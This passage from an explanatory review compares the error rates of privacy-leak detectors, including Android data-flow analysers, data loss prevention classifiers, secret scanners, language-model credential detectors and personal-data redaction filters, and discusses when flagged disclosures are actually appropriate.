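The researchers ran AppIntent on 750 malicious apps and the top 1,000 free apps from Google Play. The first step proposed 582 cases, and the second eliminated 164 that could not happen, many of them in code that never runs. The researchers judged all 13 location transmissions in the Google Play apps to be intended, but only 4 of 50 in the malicious apps. The paper gives inconsistent totals for apps with unintended transmissions, 224 of 252 in its introduction and 245 of 358 in its results section.

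AppIntent has no error rate in the usual sense, because a person makes the final decision. Yang and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen replays to three Android experts, who all agreed with the researchers' verdict in 98 cases. In the other two, the app sent the phone's identification number, and two of the experts thought the app needed to send it. This is good evidence that specialists can interpret the replays consistently, but nobody asked the users what they had intended.

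Chen and Zhu's *DroidJust* makes the judgment without a human, by checking what happens after the transmission. It counts a transmission as justified if the server's reply leads to something the user can see, hear or feel. For example, if a weather app sends a location, receives a forecast over the same connection and displays it, the transmission is justified. If the reply comes over a different connection, DroidJust checks whether the two server addresses match.

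Chen and Zhu downloaded 6,111 Google Play apps and could analyse 5,019. Of these, 210 sent private data, and DroidJust found a justification for 181. They inspected the other 29 by hand. Fifteen secretly sent data for no apparent function, four contained analytics software that gave the user nothing in return, and ten, about a third of those flagged, were anti-theft, tracking or spying apps that did what they advertised. DroidJust also flagged 274 of 298 malicious apps known to steal data, or 92%. One main reason for the misses was that some apps download their harmful code later.

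### Reading the screen

A user can also learn about a transmission from the words on the screen. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *FlowIntent*, used the example of two alarm clock apps that send the phone's location. If one also displays a weather forecast, its user has some reason to expect the transmission. FlowIntent looks for such clues in the app's name, description and front-page text.

From more than 20,000 apps, FlowIntent found 1,626 that shared a location within a minute of starting. It selected 634 where it considered this expected and 634 where it didn't, then trained three text classifiers to tell the two groups apart. It kept only the 1,002 cases on which all three agreed, and 966 of those verdicts (96.4%) were correct. The best single classifier got about 95% right on all 1,268 cases, so discarding a fifth of them improved accuracy only slightly.

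They then used these verdicts to train another classifier that analyses only network traffic, so a company could run it without installing anything on phones. It was about 91% accurate and detected 89% of the improper location transmissions. The researchers had set the correct answers themselves, so these figures measure agreement with their judgement.

The front page may have nothing to do with a particular transmission, so *FlowCog* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2018) looks for the parts of the screen that control the transmission. It starts with a private data flow that a taint tracker has found. It identifies the events that set off the flow, such as a tap on "Submit", and the conditions that could stop it, such as a check that the password is strong enough. Then it collects the text and images around these controls and uses a classifier to decide whether they explain the flow. For instance,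 when a calling app sends the user's phone number to its server, FlowCog accepts the flow because the user has filled in a form labelled "Phone Number" and tapped "Submit".

This method can give different verdicts on two flows in the same app. FlowCog accepted a flow in which a pregnancy calculator sent an email address after showing the words "Send" and "Email Address". It flagged another in which the app's advertising component sent web addresses from its own database with no explanation on the screen.

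Pan and colleagues tested FlowCog on flows from ordinary and malicious apps and reported 90.1% precision and 93.1% recall. They call a justified flow "positive", the reverse of the usual convention, so the 6.9% of positives that FlowCog missed are false alarms. In a later paper also titled *FlowCog*, Du, Pan and colleagues repeated the test on a larger set of apps in English and Chinese. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, so they replaced it with a neural network, which reached 95.4%. The table uses the published counts to show the two errors that matter to an operator.

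| Test | Justified disclosures flagged | Unjustified disclosures let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FlowIntent, cases with a unanimous vote | 29 of 489 (6%) | 7 of 513 (1%) |
| FlowCog, original classifier, English | 49 of 713 (7%) | 73 of 529 (14%) |
| FlowCog, original classifier, English and Chinese | 1,347 of 5,230 (26%) | 1,677 of 5,215 (32%) |
| FlowCog, neural network, English and Chinese | 303 of 5,136 (6%) | 179 of 5,309 (3%) |

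Results also varied with the type of data. Du and colleagues' breakdown by permission shows that FlowCog flagged 20 of 84 justified location flows (24%), but only one of 67 justified phone-number flows. They explain that many different words on a screen, such as "map" or "local weather", can justify using a location, while the need for a phone number is usually stated on the form.

These error rates cover only the apps that the software finished analysing within the time limit, which were 1,885 of 6,000 in the English set and 7,871 of 20,000 in the larger set. FlowCog may do worse on the remaining apps if they are more complicated.

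### Where the evidence ran out

The transmitted data could not show what the user wanted, so all four tools relied on the taps before a transmission, the reply after it or the words on the screen. Such evidence can be missing even when the disclosure is proper. For example, an anti-theft app texts the phone's owner when a thief changes the SIM card, but shows nothing on the phone so that the thief won't notice. DroidJust flags the app because nothing appears on the phone. Chen and Zhu think the flag is appropriate because the code behaves like spyware, and they point out that an analyst can recognise such an app by reading its description.

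Accepting a transmission because it produces a visible result can also be too permissive. DroidJust accepts an app sending the user's location to an advertising company if the app displays the advertisement that comes back. Enck and colleagues counted such transmissions as potential misuse when the user had not consented, and Fu and colleagues treated any location sent to an advertising or analytics company as improper. Each group measured its tool against a norm it had chosen, so comparing their error rates doesn't show which tool best recognises a leak. Chen and Zhu admit that a determined attacker could add a small visible effect to make a harmful transmission look useful.

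Text on the screen may explain why an app needs some information but not who receives it. Fu and colleagues examined 896 location transmissions from apps whose front page gave a good reason to share a location, and found that 43 were improper. A weather app, for example, has to send the location to its forecast service, but the forecast on the screen doesn't explain why an advertiser should get the location too. FlowIntent's developers used lists of known advertising servers to catch some of these cases, which means they needed information about the recipient as well as the user's expectations.

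The user's intention is also the wrong test when a disclosure affects someone else. SMS Irritate, an app from a malware collection, sends large numbers of text messages to a phone number the user chooses. FlowCog accepts this because the screen shows "Number of SMS to flood" and the user knows what will happen, but the person receiving the messages hasn't agreed to it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues classed 9 of 10 transmissions of contact lists in the Google Play apps as intended. The user may well have wanted to share the list, but nobody asked the people whose names and numbers were on it.

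## What do false-alarm studies of company leak filters and secret scanners show?

In the phone studies, researchers tried to judge whether each disclosure was justified. Studies of company leak filters and secret scanners usually test only whether software can recognise a confidential document or a real password. Their error rates therefore mostly measure recognition errors rather than how often a filter would interrupt a proper disclosure.

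### Teaching a filter what is confidential

The simplest data loss prevention (DLP) software searches for keywords or for hashes of known files, and both methods are too coarse. If "Project Heron" is on the keyword list, the filter blocks the press release along with the secret plans, and it misses any plan that leaves out the name. A hash matches only exact copies of a file, so the filter misses a copy with one word changed. Hart, Manadhata and Johnson added in *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (2011) that rules can't describe everything a company considers confidential, and that the IT staff who write them would have to read the secrets first. All three worked in the research laboratory of Symantec, which sold DLP software.

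They trained a text classifier instead. It learns which words are typical of a company's confidential documents and which are typical of its public ones, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a new document. If the total is above a threshold, it classifies the document as secret.

This worked badly on documents unrelated to the company. Common words such as "policy" and "procedure" could get a strong weight towards "secret" because of how the training documents happened to use them. Also, 40% of the classifiers leaned towards "secret" by default, so a text with few familiar words could set off an alarm. Their slides include the question, "Can the organization even describe what is not secret?" A company can collect examples of its secrets, but hardly of everything else its staff might send.

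Their solution, "supplement and adjust", works as follows:

1. Supplement: they add 10,000 random Wikipedia articles to the training set as examples of text that isn't secret, but add no new words to the classifier's vocabulary. The classifier then learns that "policy" is common in ordinary writing.
2. Adjust: the extra examples make the classifier miss more secrets, so they move the threshold back towards the harmless documents, close to the one that looks most like a secret.

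A second classifier then corrects some of the remaining mistakes by sorting documents into secret, public and unrelated. One of the measures it uses is the share of a document's less common words that appear in none of the secret training documents. For the military contractor DynCorp, this share averaged 54% in secret documents and 96% in unrelated ones.

On average, the finished system missed 1.6% of secret documents. It wrongly flagged 0.46% of the companies' public documents and almost no unrelated ones. Only 0.47% of its alarms were false, but that figure depends on the share of secrets in the test. Suppose a company sends 100,000 documents, of which 100 are secret. If all the others resemble its public documents, the filter raises about 98 real alarms and 460 false ones, so 18% of its alarms are real. If only a tenth of the others resemble public documents and the rest are unrelated,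 there are about 46 false alarms, and 68% of alarms are real. Axelsson's intrusion detectors had the same problem with rare events.

The test documents were also substitutes for the files a filter would check in real use. They included 23 leaked DynCorp documents, 102 from leaders of the Transcendental Meditation movement, a private Mormon handbook and 399 business emails from Enron. For Google, posts from its product blogs were treated as secret and posts from its public relations blogs as public. Since Google had published both, that test measured whether the classifier could tell two kinds of blog post apart.

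All of these are recognition errors. Hart and colleagues required the classifier to work without metadata, so it would classify a merger plan the same way whether an employee sent it to the company's lawyer or to a competitor. They left filtering inside an organisation as an open question. The recipient matters even more there, because many employees are allowed to read documents that others are not.

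### Harmless documents that language models flagged

A language model can use much more of a document's meaning than a list of word weights can, but it may still raise too many alarms. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested several models on sorting 1,000 synthetic documents into categories such as credentials, medical and safe. The 250 safe documents included tutorials, ordinary code and business emails.

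Dobrovolskyi also tested some of the models on real documents, including 80 cybersecurity publications from the American standards agency NIST, all of them safe. The table shows the share of safe documents that each system put in another category.

| System | Synthetic safe documents flagged | NIST publications flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam, Dobrovolskyi's own model | 2.0% | 0% |
| 48 text patterns, no model | 12.8% | – |
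| Claude Opus 4 | 22.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 8.8% |

The same person wrote the benchmark, assembled the training data and built Beam, the winning system. Beam had trained on other NIST publications and on the exact instructions used in the test, while the general models received those instructions for the first time. The synthetic set contains borderline cases designed to confuse a classifier, which may be why the general models flagged far fewer of the real documents. Two reviewers rechecked 200 documents from both tests and decided that the label was wrong in 15 of the 25 cases where Beam disagreed with it.

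The four general models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to current ones. They do show that a model can be very good at finding credentials and still flag a lot of harmless text. GPT-5 and Gemini recognised at least 99% of the documents containing credentials. The text patterns flagged fewer safe documents than any of the general models, but they found none of the confidential or medical documents.

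Dobrovolskyi also measured recognition errors. Each document has one correct category and no recipient, so a system is scored as correct for flagging a hospital letter even if the hospital is sending it to the patient. The headline accuracy, 95% for Beam, is even less useful to an operator because it counts as errors 32 medical documents that Beam classed as personal data or confidential. A filter would have stopped them under any of these labels.

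### What security teams report

Company surveys better reflect the alerts that people handle in practice. According to Cyberhaven's *DLP False Positives* (2026), a survey of 300 security leaders found that 51% of DLP alerts are false on average, and 65% of the leaders said harmless alerts overwhelm their teams. Cyberhaven sells a DLP product that it advertises as producing 90% fewer false positives than older ones, so it benefits commercially from reporting a high false-positive rate.

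The survey figure is still interesting because Cyberhaven counts both kinds of error as false positives. Its "content-match" false positives are recognition errors, such as flagging invoice numbers that look like card numbers. Its "workflow" false positives are appropriateness errors, such as flagging a contract sent to the company's outside lawyers through an approved file-sharing service, a quarterly report that the finance department emails to the auditor, or a payroll file that the personnel department sends to the firm that pays the staff.

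Cyberhaven doesn't break down the 51% by type, although the types need different remedies. Cisco's *Reduce DLP False Positives with Data Matching Exclusions*, a guide for administrators, explains how to exclude harmless data that happens to match a pattern, such as a number that resembles a social security number. This helps with the invoice, but the payroll file contains real social security numbers, so the company has to specify in the filter which firm may receive them.

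There is little independent evidence. The 51% figure comes from security leaders' answers to a vendor, not from alert logs. Hart and colleagues tested their filter on collected documents and Dobrovolskyi used mostly synthetic ones, so neither observed a filter at work in a company. To measure appropriateness errors in a company, a researcher would have to read the flagged messages and check whether someone had authorised each transfer. That takes far more access and time than scoring software against labelled files.

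### Nine secret scanners on one benchmark

Scanning public code for leaks is easier because the setting is always the same. Anyone can read the code, so nearly every working credential in it is a leak. A scanner that recognised credentials perfectly would be right most of the time without any information about the recipient.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners, five of them open-source. It used SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 possible secrets from 818 public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Two researchers had labelled each one by hand, and 15,084 were real. Many of the real ones were copies of the same secret in different files or versions, which left 4,457 distinct secrets. Recall in the table is the share of these distinct secrets that a scanner found at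 least once in the right repository.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% |
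| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

None of the nine secret scanners had both high precision and high recall. GitHub's scanner was the most precise, but it reported only 3% of secrets with the exact file, line and version. Developers need those details because they have to remove every copy of a secret.

The benchmark favours Gitleaks and TruffleHog because its creators used them to collect the possible secrets. This may partly explain Gitleaks's high recall. Basak and colleagues also counted an alert as false whenever the string wasn't among the benchmark's real secrets, so a scanner would lose precision if it found a genuine secret missing from the benchmark. The scanners have changed since 2023, so the ranking may no longer hold.

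The researchers inspected 50 false alarms from each tool to find their causes. Many came from overly general patterns. One pattern matched any string ending in "key" or "token", including "testkey" and "sampletoken". Another flagged the Unix command "pwd", which displays the current folder, as a password. TruffleHog flagged part of a web address in GitLab's manual, "add-a-file-using-the-", as a GitLab access token because it was a suitable length and appeared near the word "gitlab".

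Measures of randomness also failed. TruffleHog gave "ThisIsAReallyLongString" an entropy of about 4.1 bits per character, slightly more than a longer string of random-looking letters and digits. The phrase has 18 different characters among its 23, and entropy doesn't measure whether they form English words.

The causes of missed secrets differed from the causes of false alarms. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was one of the five file types with the most real secrets. Whispers' rules had not been updated since August 2021, and TruffleHog had no rules for some services' keys.

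Some scanners can also test a key by contacting the service that issued it. With this option on, TruffleHog's precision rose from 6% to 90%, and its output fell from about 91,000 alerts to 611. About 550 of those alerts were real, down from 5,426 without the option. The owners may have revoked many of the missing keys, but TruffleHog also drops a working key if it can't reach the service. Verification is very good at filtering out strings mistaken for keys, but it doesn't show whether the person who can see a working key is supposed to have it.

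### Why developers stop reading warnings

In this test, SpectralOps produced 324 alerts for every real secret. A developer who keeps finding harmless strings may start dismissing alerts without reading them, known as alert fatigue. Basak and colleagues cite the security researchers Chess and McGraw, who warn that a high share of false positives can lead to 100% false negatives because people stop using the tool.

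There is limited direct evidence that false alarms lead developers to ignore warnings. Basak and colleagues mention a 2021 survey by Rahman and others at an anonymous technology company, where developers bypassed a scanner's alerts because so many were false. The developers' explanation is plausible, but it comes from one company and doesn't show that they would deal with the warnings if there were fewer. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, says that developers ignore warnings because 25% to 99% of them are false. That range matches the precision figures from the nine-tool comparison, so it describes how the scanners performed on one benchmark rather than how developers behave.

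Exposed keys often keep working for years. Truffle Security, the company that makes TruffleHog, scanned 224 million public repositories (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). In July 2026 it tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009.

Ignored warnings could explain some of these working credentials, but many owners may never have received one. GitHub's push protection now stops developers from uploading credentials of types it recognises, and Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which those types reach public code. However, 51.8% of the working credentials were of types that push protection doesn't recognise, so the developers who uploaded them can't have ignored this warning.

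### Judging a secret by what it protects

Even a correct warning may not be worth a developer's time. In the AssetHarvester paper, Basak and colleagues compare two passwords from public code. One is "123456", which looks like a placeholder but protects a customer database at a public internet address. The other, "332315Yuan@", looks real but belongs to a test database on "localhost", the developer's own computer, which outsiders normally can't reach. Someone who saw only the two strings would probably deal with the test database's password first, even though the customer database is at greater risk.

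AssetHarvester therefore looks for the database that each password opens. This is easy when the password and the database's address are in the same line of text, as in "mysql://root:root@10.0.0.1:3306/test", where the password comes before the @ sign and the address after it. In a sample of 100 pairs, 54 had this form. In another 39, the password and address were in separate strings in the same file, and in the remaining seven they were in different files.

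AssetHarvester uses text patterns for the first group. For the others, it follows data through the program, much as TaintDroid followed private data through a phone. If one file sets a password variable to "123456" and another passes that variable to a function that connects to a database, AssetHarvester can link the password to the database address in the function call. It also uses quicker rules of thumb.

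The researchers tested the tool on 1,791 pairs of passwords and databases from 188 repositories containing Python code. Of the pairs it reported, 97% were correct, and it found 90% of all pairs. The researchers also emailed 100 developers to check their own matching of passwords to databases, and all 27 who replied said it was correct. These results again measure recognition. The researchers did not test whether developers who received the extra information fixed the dangerous leaks sooner.

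The idea is useful because it changes the test from whether a string looks like a password to what a stranger could do with it. Some cases remain unclear. A database at a public address may be a demo that anyone is welcome to use, and a developer may have reused the localhost password elsewhere.

### Language models as a second stage

Language models can use the surrounding code to reject false matches. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used patterns to find possible secrets in SecretBench, then gave a model each string with a 200-character window of the code around it. The best model was LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small open model they had trained further on labelled examples. In a test with 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, it missed 37 secrets and raised four false alarms.

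This is a big improvement on patterns alone, which would have flagged all 3,000. About 15% of the strings in SecretBench are real secrets, and at that rate 98.5% of the model's alarms would be correct. If only one string in a thousand were a real secret, about 27% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The test may also have been easier than real use, because SecretBench contains many copies of the same secrets and a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data.

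The errors also depend on who decides what counts as a secret. SecretBench labels some keys as sensitive although their names begin with "pk_test", a prefix that the payment company Stripe uses for test versions of keys that developers may put in public web pages. The model classified these keys as harmless, and the scoring counted this as a recognition error, although the disagreement is about what should be secret. Rahman and colleagues think that the benchmark may reflect a real risk from leaked test keys, and that the definition is ambiguous.

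In another example, a login function accepts the user name "user123" and the password "password". The researchers praise the model for calling these harmless because they lack the randomness of real secrets. But if that function ran on a real website, anyone who read the code could log in, just as anyone could open the customer database with "123456". The label depends on how the password looks, and the 200 characters around it may not show where the program runs.

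The model sometimes classified the same string differently in different pieces of code. Rahman and colleagues list this as a weakness to fix. It may well be one in some cases, but different classifications can also be correct, because the same string can be a real password in one file and an example in another.

In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to turn each credential into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier to sort these into eight types, such as passwords, private keys and access tokens. Their system beat the previous best by 13% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The labels don't record who is allowed to see a credential, so the score doesn't measure errors about whether a disclosure is appropriate.

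### Credentials that people mean to show

Some credentials, or strings that look like them, are left visible on purpose. A detector that gives them all the same label, as OpenAI's Privacy Filter does with "secret", needs more information to handle them correctly.

| Case | Does the string grant access? | When is it proper to show it? | What a check needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample key in a manual | No | Always | Whether the issuer accepts the key |
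| Key meant for public web pages | Yes, to services the owner chose to open | Always, while that remains true | Which services the key can use now |
| Decoy planted to catch intruders | No, but using it alerts the owner | Wherever the owner planted it | Which credentials are decoys |
| New key that a tool displays once | Yes | To the person who requested it | Who is looking, and whether this is the first display |

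A scanner that flags a sample key has made a recognition error, and Basak and colleagues found many of these. Testing the key with its issuer usually shows whether it works. The test also catches working keys pasted into tutorials by mistake.

Decoys are harder for scanners to handle. A security team might leave a fake database password in a private repository, where no employee has any reason to use it, so that any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. A scanner that reports the decoy wastes a developer's time, and a developer who removes it disables the trap. Testing the password doesn't help, because the test looks like an intrusion. The team could tell the scanner to ignore the decoy, but if that instruction is in the same repository, the intruder can read it too.

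The clearest appropriateness errors occur with tools that issue credentials. Many services store only a hash of a new key, so they can't display the key again. If a privacy check masks it, the customer has to request another, which the check will also mask. The key is real and works, so a better detection pattern or a test with the issuer wouldn't prevent the false alarm. The check should still flag the same key if it later appears in a log file. SecretBench can't measure how often scanners raise this kind of false alarm, because it contains strings from stored files and doesn't record who requested a key.

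### A public key that became a secret

A key meant for public web pages can also become a secret without changing. Google's API keys all begin with "AIza". For years, Google told developers that these keys weren't secrets, and its instructions for adding a Google map to a website had them paste the key into the page. Google used the key mainly to identify which project to bill.

Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how this changed. Leon's report appeared on the website of Truffle Security, which also sells a way to find such keys. The problem arises in three steps:

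1. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it on a web page, as Google advises.
2. Later, a colleague turns on access to Gemini, Google's AI model, for the same project.
3. If nobody has restricted the key, it now works for Gemini too, and Google sends the developer no warning.

Anyone who copies the key from the page can use Gemini at the owner's expense and may be able to read files the owner has uploaded to it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out in *26th February 2026* that an owner could easily create this risk by accident.

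Truffle Security searched a November 2025 archive of web pages and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included large banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. According to CPO Magazine, the security firm Quokka later found 35,000 exposed Google keys in about 250,000 apps, but only those with access to Gemini pose the same risk.

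Google first said in November 2025 that the system worked as intended. After Truffle Security showed it examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug and began to block exposed keys from using Gemini. In early February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause. Abbi Labs, which also sells a scanner, still warns in its November 2026 developer guide, *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, that the string doesn't show which kind of key it is, and that what matters is which services the key can use.

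In terms of contextual integrity, the information type changed from a billing identifier to a credential. In the pharmacy example, such a change altered the text, but here the web page stayed the same. Flagging the key would have been a false alarm when the developer published it, but correct after the colleague turned on Gemini.

This also limits what a labelled benchmark can measure. Two careful researchers could have marked such a key as harmless in 2022, and their label could be wrong today. A classifier trained on that label would learn to ignore a working credential. Scanning only new code would miss the key, because the old page doesn't change. The owner has to check again whenever the key's permissions change. Leon advises owners to start with their oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those when Google still said it was safe.

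## What goes wrong when personal-data detectors meet text that needs the personal data?

A password in public code is nearly always there by mistake, but a name in a medical note or an address in a delivery message usually has a purpose. A personal-data filter will therefore correctly label many strings that the reader needs. Privacy Filter, OpenAI's free detector, is a useful case because OpenAI has described its weaknesses in detail and other researchers have tried it on their own texts.

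### How Privacy Filter labels a text

Privacy Filter has eight labels. Six begin with "private" (person, address, email, phone, URL and date), and the other two are account numbers and secrets. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can mask a text before sending it anywhere.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it calculates a score for each of 33 classes. One class means that the token isn't sensitive. The other 32 combine the eight labels with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of a sensitive passage, or a passage of just one token. If every word were one token, the correct classes for "lives at 12 3rd St." would be:

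```
lives   not sensitive
at      not sensitive
12      address, beginning
3rd     address, middle
St.     address, end
```

Choosing the best class for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as an address that ends without having begun. A decoder therefore compares whole sequences of classes. In simplified form:

score of a sequence = sum of its token scores + sum of its transition scores

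The decoder rules out impossible transitions and picks the sequence with the highest score. An operator can adjust six of the settings behind the transition scores. For example, making it easier for the decoder to start a sensitive passage masks more text, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

These settings only make the filter flag more or less text. An operator can't use them to make an exception for customers viewing their own addresses. No one can redefine a label while the filter is running, either. According to OpenAI, that requires further training on new examples.

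### Deciding who is private from nearby words

The "private person" label covers a private person's name, including any username that identifies them. The phone and address labels likewise apply to numbers and places associated with a private person. OpenAI says in its announcement that the model is better at distinguishing public information, which it should keep, from information about private individuals that it should remove.

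The filter has to make this distinction from the text alone. "Anna Berg called about Thursday" could refer to a mayor or a patient. Even if Anna Berg is the mayor, her prescriptions aren't public. The label describes the type of person, but whether a disclosure is appropriate also depends on the type of information and who receives it.

The announcement includes a sample email in which Maya Chen writes to Jordan about a product launch. The filter masks both names, Chen's email address and Chen's phone number, which fits the definitions. It also masks the launch date as a "private date" and the number of a project file as an "account number". OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth, so masking the launch date looks like a recognition error. The four correct masks would be harmless in a company's logs, one of the uses OpenAI intends, but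 in the email Jordan receives they would remove the details needed to reply.

OpenAI also tested how much the filter relies on the surrounding words. It compared a bare number such as "442 222 47571" with the same number before or after words like "my home landline number". The table shows the filter's recall in each case.

| Type | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone number | 32% | 57% | 92% |
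| Private date | 22% | 50% | 89% |
| Address | 21% | 37% | 41% |
| Secret | 36% | 42% | 71% |
| All eight types | 58% | 71% | 86% |

As a result, a chat assistant's wording can decide whether its answer gets through. Suppose a customer asks which phone number the pharmacy has on file. The filter will probably let the digits through if the assistant sends them alone, but mask them if it writes "Your phone number is" first, even though the disclosure is equally proper in both cases.

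The filter also works better when clues are close to the personal data. In another test, a user says early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later writes "marigold" followed by the number. The further apart the two messages were, the more often the filter missed the number. OpenAI thinks the filter's training data contained too few examples of this kind.

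### The failures OpenAI lists, and the scores

The failures OpenAI lists include missed identifiers, such as uncommon names, initials and credentials in a new format, and false alarms. The filter may mask public organisations, places or ordinary nouns when the wording is ambiguous, and it may mistake hashes, placeholders and sample keys for secrets. It can also get the boundaries of a passage wrong. When OpenAI spelled identifiers in the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 27%, partly because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names.

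OpenAI's filter had 94% precision and 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in several languages. OpenAI found that many of the apparent false alarms were real personal data that the benchmark hadn't labeled, and correcting for this raised precision to 97%. On credentials in program code, recall was 96.5% but precision was only 74.7%, so about a quarter of the tokens that the filter marked as secret weren't part of a real credential. Distinguishing real secrets from fake ones seems to be hard even for a detector that OpenAI trained to do it.

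A third benchmark, SPY, contains synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. It counts only information about the person asking as personal data. The filter also flagged information about other people, which was one reason its precision was only 41%. Precision rose to 89% after further training on 1% of the examples, and to 96% after training on 10%.

Training can therefore teach a detector a different norm, in this case about whose data to mask. This works because the text usually shows who is asking and the rule is the same in every example. But the pharmacy's norm depends on who receives the address. If the text doesn't show that, a detector can't learn the norm from any number of labelled sentences.

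### One in nine harmless characters

Hospitals remove identifying details from medical notes before researchers use them. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, built a system that does this on a hospital's own computers. They trained one version on 4,470 Dutch-language notes from Antwerp University Hospital and another only on synthetic notes.

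They compared both versions with other detectors, including Privacy Filter, on 300 other notes from the same hospital and 100 from a Belgian general practice. "Found" in the table is the share of identifying characters a system removed. "Lost" is the share of all other characters it removed by mistake.

| System | Hospital: found | Hospital: lost | General practice: found | General practice: lost |
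| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedDeID, trained on hospital notes | 98.9% | 0.24% | 87.0% | 0.29% |
| MedDeID, trained on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 0.83% | 90.3% | 1.22% |
| deidentify, an earlier Dutch model | 86.4% | 0.56% | 68.6% | 5.73% |
| OpenMed multilingual filter | 49.1% | 0.96% | 37.1% | 8.25% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 72.1% | 0.61% | 66.9% | 11.46% |

In the general practice, Privacy Filter removed about one harmless character in nine. In a note with 3,000 harmless characters, it would remove 344 of them, or perhaps 55 words, while the hospital-trained system would remove about nine characters. Privacy Filter also missed a third of the identifying text, so a more cautious setting could not explain the losses.

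The 11.46% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 20%, which suggests that the losses varied a lot from note to note. All the notes came from one practice, and a single researcher labelled them. Hellemans and colleagues also used Privacy Filter without adapting it to Dutch medical notes, although OpenAI recommends testing and training it for the local text. But the comparison is a fair picture of what happens when somebody uses a general detector as installed.

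The deidentify model was made for Dutch medical records, yet its losses also rose about tenfold between the hospital and the general practice, so language alone doesn't explain the result. Privacy Filter had done reasonably well on the Dutch part of PII-Masking-300k, with 89% precision and 94% recall. But that text was generated, and the scores didn't reliably predict how the model would handle a doctor's notes.

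### What a clinician loses

Most of Privacy Filter's losses came from passages that contained no identifying text. Hellemans and colleagues put laboratory results, medicine names, device numbers and medical terms named after people into their synthetic notes because detectors easily mistake these for identifiers. Masking these words could hide a test result or a diagnosis from a doctor reading the note, as when a filter takes "Parkinson" for a surname.

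Correct masks can also remove medical information. The date of an operation can help to identify a patient, but a reader needs to know whether a fever began two days or two months after it. MedDeID therefore shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals. It also makes ages less exact, but keeps more detail for small children. It gives a two-month-old baby's age in weeks and days, because rounding it to "0 years" would discard information that a paediatrician needs.

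In the general-practice notes, 6% of dates and ages were missed, only partly covered, mislabelled or converted incorrectly. Shifted dates can also reveal information about the originals. About 91% of the hospital's notes were written from Monday to Friday, so an attacker could rule out shifts that move too many of them to a weekend.

The method suits a research archive, whose readers don't need to know who the patient is, but a surgeon who receives a referral letter needs the name and date of birth. MedDeID's hospital-trained version found 98.9% of identifying text, about as much as the two doctors who labelled the notes, so it would remove these details from the letter more reliably than Privacy Filter. Under the study's scoring, every removed identifier counts as a success, including those the surgeon needs.

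### Two meanings of context

The same assumption is part of the usual definition of redaction. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of language model as redaction tools. In its definition, each token either belongs to personal data or doesn't, and the correct output replaces all the personal data with placeholders such as [NAME]. The definition leaves out who will receive the text and for what purpose.

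They do stress that a redaction tool needs context, for example to tell whether "Jordan" is a person or a country. Context here means the neighbouring words, which prevent recognition errors, whereas in contextual integrity it means the setting of the disclosure. A tool could correctly identify Jordan as the customer and still mask the name in a letter to Jordan.

They measure errors that fit their definition. They check whether a model masked the right passage and labeled it correctly, whether personal data leaked through, and how much of the meaning survived. Lost meaning is at least a sign of over-withholding, though it doesn't show whether the reader should have had the lost part.

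### Keeping what a question needs

CAPID adds one piece of the missing context, the purpose. Ponomarenko and colleagues trained a small model to decide which personal details a question needs, such as the tired warehouse supervisor's job and back pain, but not the home town or the children. It runs on the user's side, before the text goes to an outside chatbot. For a personal detail p and a question q, it estimates:

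r(p, q) = 1 if the answer needs the detail, and 0 if it doesn't

The software then masks only the details that score 0.

They needed training examples in which the same kind of detail is sometimes necessary and sometimes not. They had language models produce them in steps:

1. Choose two types of personal data, such as health and occupation, and a topic for which both matter.
2. Write a sentence about a problem that contains both details.
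3. Add unrelated facts about the person that contain other personal data.
4. Write a question about the problem, then remove words that point too directly to the necessary details.
5. Rewrite the text so that the necessary details don't always come first.

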